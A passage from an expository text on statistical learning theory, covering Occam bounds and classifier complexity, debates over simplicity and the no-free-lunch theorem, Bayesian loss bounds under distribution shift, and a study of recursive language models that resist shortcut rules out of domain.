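Whether short classifiers exist depends on the process that produces the data. Epstein (2022), in *On the Kolmogorov Complexity of Binary Classifiers*, proves that the average length of the shortest program that fits every label in a sample is between H and H + K(p), up to logarithmic terms. H is the entropy of the labels given the inputs, which measures their noise in bits, and K(p) is the complexity of the distribution that produces the examples.

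If there is no noise and a 500-bit program describes the source, some classifier of roughly 500 bits fits the labels. With m = 1,000 training examples, the Occam bound on its error is about 35%. If the source takes thousands of bits to describe, there may be no short classifier, and Epstein constructs sources for which the average reaches the upper limit. A complicated source doesn't always need a long classifier, since it may produce complicated inputs that all have the same label.

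The Occam bound holds for every data distribution, but it is low only when some classifier with a short description fits the data. Whether real problems are like this is an empirical question. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that mathematics can't settle it and that their observations may not hold for all data sets. Their sample may also be biased, because people seldom publish labelled data for problems they expect no learner to solve. Sterkenburg cites a similar point from a textbook, that people tend to ignore problems on which Occam's razor fails.

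The philosopher John Norton draws the stronger conclusion that a preference for simplicity is only a stand-in for particular facts about the subject under study. If he is right, any justification of the preference from learning theory is circular, because it works only where the facts already favour the chosen ordering of classifiers.

### Replies to the charge of circularity

Sterkenburg accepts that the theorems don't determine which code to use, but he defends the preference for simple classifiers as a strategy. He applies the word "simple" to classes of low VC dimension, not to single classifiers. Unlike description length, VC dimension doesn't depend on how the classifiers are described. A learner can be guaranteed to find nearly the best classifier in a class, whatever the distribution, only if the class has finite VC dimension. The guarantee is relative to the class, so even the best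 classifier in it may be poor.

For richer classes, Sterkenburg borrows an idea that Grünwald calls luckiness. Suppose there are 100 nested classes, with VC dimensions from 1 to 100. One learner treats them as a single class, and another uses structural risk minimisation with equal weights. At δ = 0.05, the second learner has a lower penalty for 95 of the 100 classes. Its penalty is 44% lower for the class of dimension 25 and 2% higher for the largest class. The second learner gains a lot if a class of low dimension contains a good classifier and loses little otherwise, so using it doesn't require believing that the world is simple.

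The same arithmetic works for codes. In the running example, the designer could give 1,024 favourite tables 11-bit names and the rest 21-bit names. For a table with no training errors, the bound falls from 1.69% to 1.06% if it is a favourite and rises to 1.76% if it isn't. These figures are the same whichever 1,024 tables the designer favours, even the most complicated ones. The argument from luck therefore gives a good reason to choose favourites in advance, but it supports simplicity only in Sterkenburg's sense, in which any small class counts as simple.

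Sterkenburg adds that the learner can find out whether its order of classes suited the problem. If the chosen classifier makes many training errors or comes from one of the last classes, the order was probably a poor match. The learner can then start again with another order, but it will usually need new data, because the guarantee covers only an order chosen before seeing the sample.

He proves that for a class of infinite VC dimension, minimising training error alone doesn't give even the weaker, nonuniform kind of learnability. But he concedes that no theorem shows that trading fit for simplicity is the only method that gives it. Cross-validation, which compares candidates on held-out parts of the data, might also work.

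In a separate reply to the no-free-lunch theorem, Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that giving every labelling equal weight amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Goldblum and colleagues illustrate this assumption with a learner that sees a million 1s in a row and still expects 0 and 1 with equal probability. Sterkenburg and Grünwald also argue that Wolpert never justified the equal weights.

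They do accept a weaker theorem that needs no average over problems. If a learner sees at most half of the possible inputs, there is some problem on which its average test error is at least 25%, although another learner would make no errors. Any fixed rule that turns data into a classifier is therefore biased towards some problems. But many standard methods take a second input besides the data, either a class or a code. Whatever that input is, these methods are guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best classifier it makes available. This is enough to justify cross-validation over choosing the candidate that does worst on held-out data, although the two are equivalent under Wolpert's theorem.

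*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) defends the original conclusion. It argues that a scientist who chooses among favourite algorithms by a fixed procedure is itself a learning algorithm, and that there is no a priori reason to trust one such scientist over another. The two positions are largely compatible, because the No Free Lunch conclusion concerns what anyone can know before making assumptions about the problem, and the other position concerns what to do once someone has chosen a class or a code.

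### When the new data are different

The bounds assume that test examples come from the same distribution as the training examples. If the distribution changes but no kind of example becomes more than ten times as common, the test error rises at most tenfold, so a bound of 1.7% becomes 17%. If the new inputs are of a kind that never occurred in training, such as indoor photographs for a classifier trained on outdoor ones, the bounds give no limit on the error.

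A guarantee for Bayesian learning avoids this assumption. Suppose that each program c in a code outputs probabilities for the possible labels, and that its weight is 2^(−ℓ(c)). The learner predicts each label with the weighted average of all the programs' probabilities, and then updates the weights by Bayes' rule. The probability that it gives to a whole string of labels is at least 2^(−ℓ(c)) times the probability that any one program c gives to it. Taking logarithms gives

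total loss of the learner ≤ total loss of c + ℓ(c) bits.

This holds for every sequence of inputs and labels, whatever produced it. If a 20-bit program predicts every label with certainty, the learner's total loss is at most 20 bits. With two classes, every mistake adds at least one bit, so the learner makes at most 20 mistakes, even if the photographs change from outdoor to indoor halfway through. The choice of language matters less here because switching languages adds the constant to the total only once. A constant of 20,000 bits spread over a million labels is 0.02 bits per label.

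The inequality doesn't limit when the mistakes happen. Several programs may agree on every outdoor photograph and disagree on indoor ones, so all 20 mistakes may come after the switch to indoor photographs. The learner also has to keep receiving labels to correct itself, so the guarantee doesn't cover a model that its developers train once and then leave unchanged.

The same argument applies to neural networks, although any single setting of continuous weights has a prior probability of zero. Let θ* be a good setting. Let V be the fraction of the prior's volume in which the log-probabilities that the network gives to labels differ from those of θ* by at most ε bits on every possible input. For m labels,

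total loss of the learner ≤ total loss of θ* + ε × m + log₂ 1/V.

With ε = 0.01 and V = 2^(−500), the extra loss over 1,000 labels is at most 510 bits.

This bound is higher because it requires the network to match θ* on every possible input. Singular learning theory, the source of the learning coefficient λ, also measures a volume of weights, but it includes every setting that does nearly as well on average over the training distribution. If that distribution contains no indoor photographs, weights that matter only for them can take any value. If the network must match θ* on indoor photographs as well, those weights must be right too, which makes V smaller and the bound higher. How much higher it is for real networks is an open question. Developers train networks by gradient descent rather than Bayes' rule, so the bound doesn't apply to them directly.

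### When the shortest rule is a shortcut

A preference for short descriptions can hurt performance outside the training distribution. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li et al., 2026) gives an example where the task is to accept strings of one or more 0s followed by the same number of 1s. The training set contains every binary string of up to four symbols, and only 01 and 0011 qualify. A rule that lists these two strings can be shorter than one that counts symbols, so MDL may select it. The rule makes no training errors, but it rejects 000111 and every longer string that it should accept.

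Yang, Li and colleagues mainly study language models that write out intermediate steps. An ordinary model reads everything it has written so far, while a recursive model opens a fresh context for each subproblem, reads only that context, and returns the answer. They prove that a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, can imitate the recursive model while reading the whole text, using only a constant factor more weights. On the training distribution, the Occam bounds for the two approaches therefore differ by little more than a constant factor.

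Another theorem concerns a rule that reads the whole text, fits the training data, and is shorter than every fitting rule that reads only the current subproblem. Such a rule must get at least one subproblem from the training data wrong when that subproblem appears on its own. If it got them all right, it would also fit the data when given only the subproblems, contradicting the assumption that every rule that does so is longer.

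They trained small transformers to evaluate arithmetic expressions whose answers are single digits, so guessing is right about 10% of the time. The written-out solutions in the training set had at most 595 tokens. The table shows the accuracy on new expressions.

| Length of the solution, relative to the training limit | Recursive model | Model that reads everything |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 | 99.6% or more | 99.6% or more |
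| 1 to 1.25 | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 2 to 2.5 | 98.6% | 10.6% |
| More than 5 | 76.4% | 9.7% |

The recursive model did worse on the longest solutions because some of the subproblems were longer than any in training. The theory guarantees correct answers only for subproblems that appeared in training and that the model fitted.

Yang, Li and colleagues also planted shortcuts in the training data. In one case, the final answer always equalled an intermediate value that the ordinary model could copy. That model scored 100% on similar data. When this match no longer held, it scored 7% and still gave the copied value 93% of the time. The recursive model, which couldn't see that value, scored 87%. In all six such tests, the ordinary model fell below 15% and the recursive model stayed at 86% or higher. The models were small and the shortcuts were deliberate, so the results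 show that the failure can happen but not how common it is in large models.

The recursive model gives an infinite description length to any rule that uses text outside the current subproblem. Its designers can do this because they know that the answer to a subproblem doesn't depend on the surrounding text. They couldn't learn this from the training data alone if a shortcut fits the data equally well.
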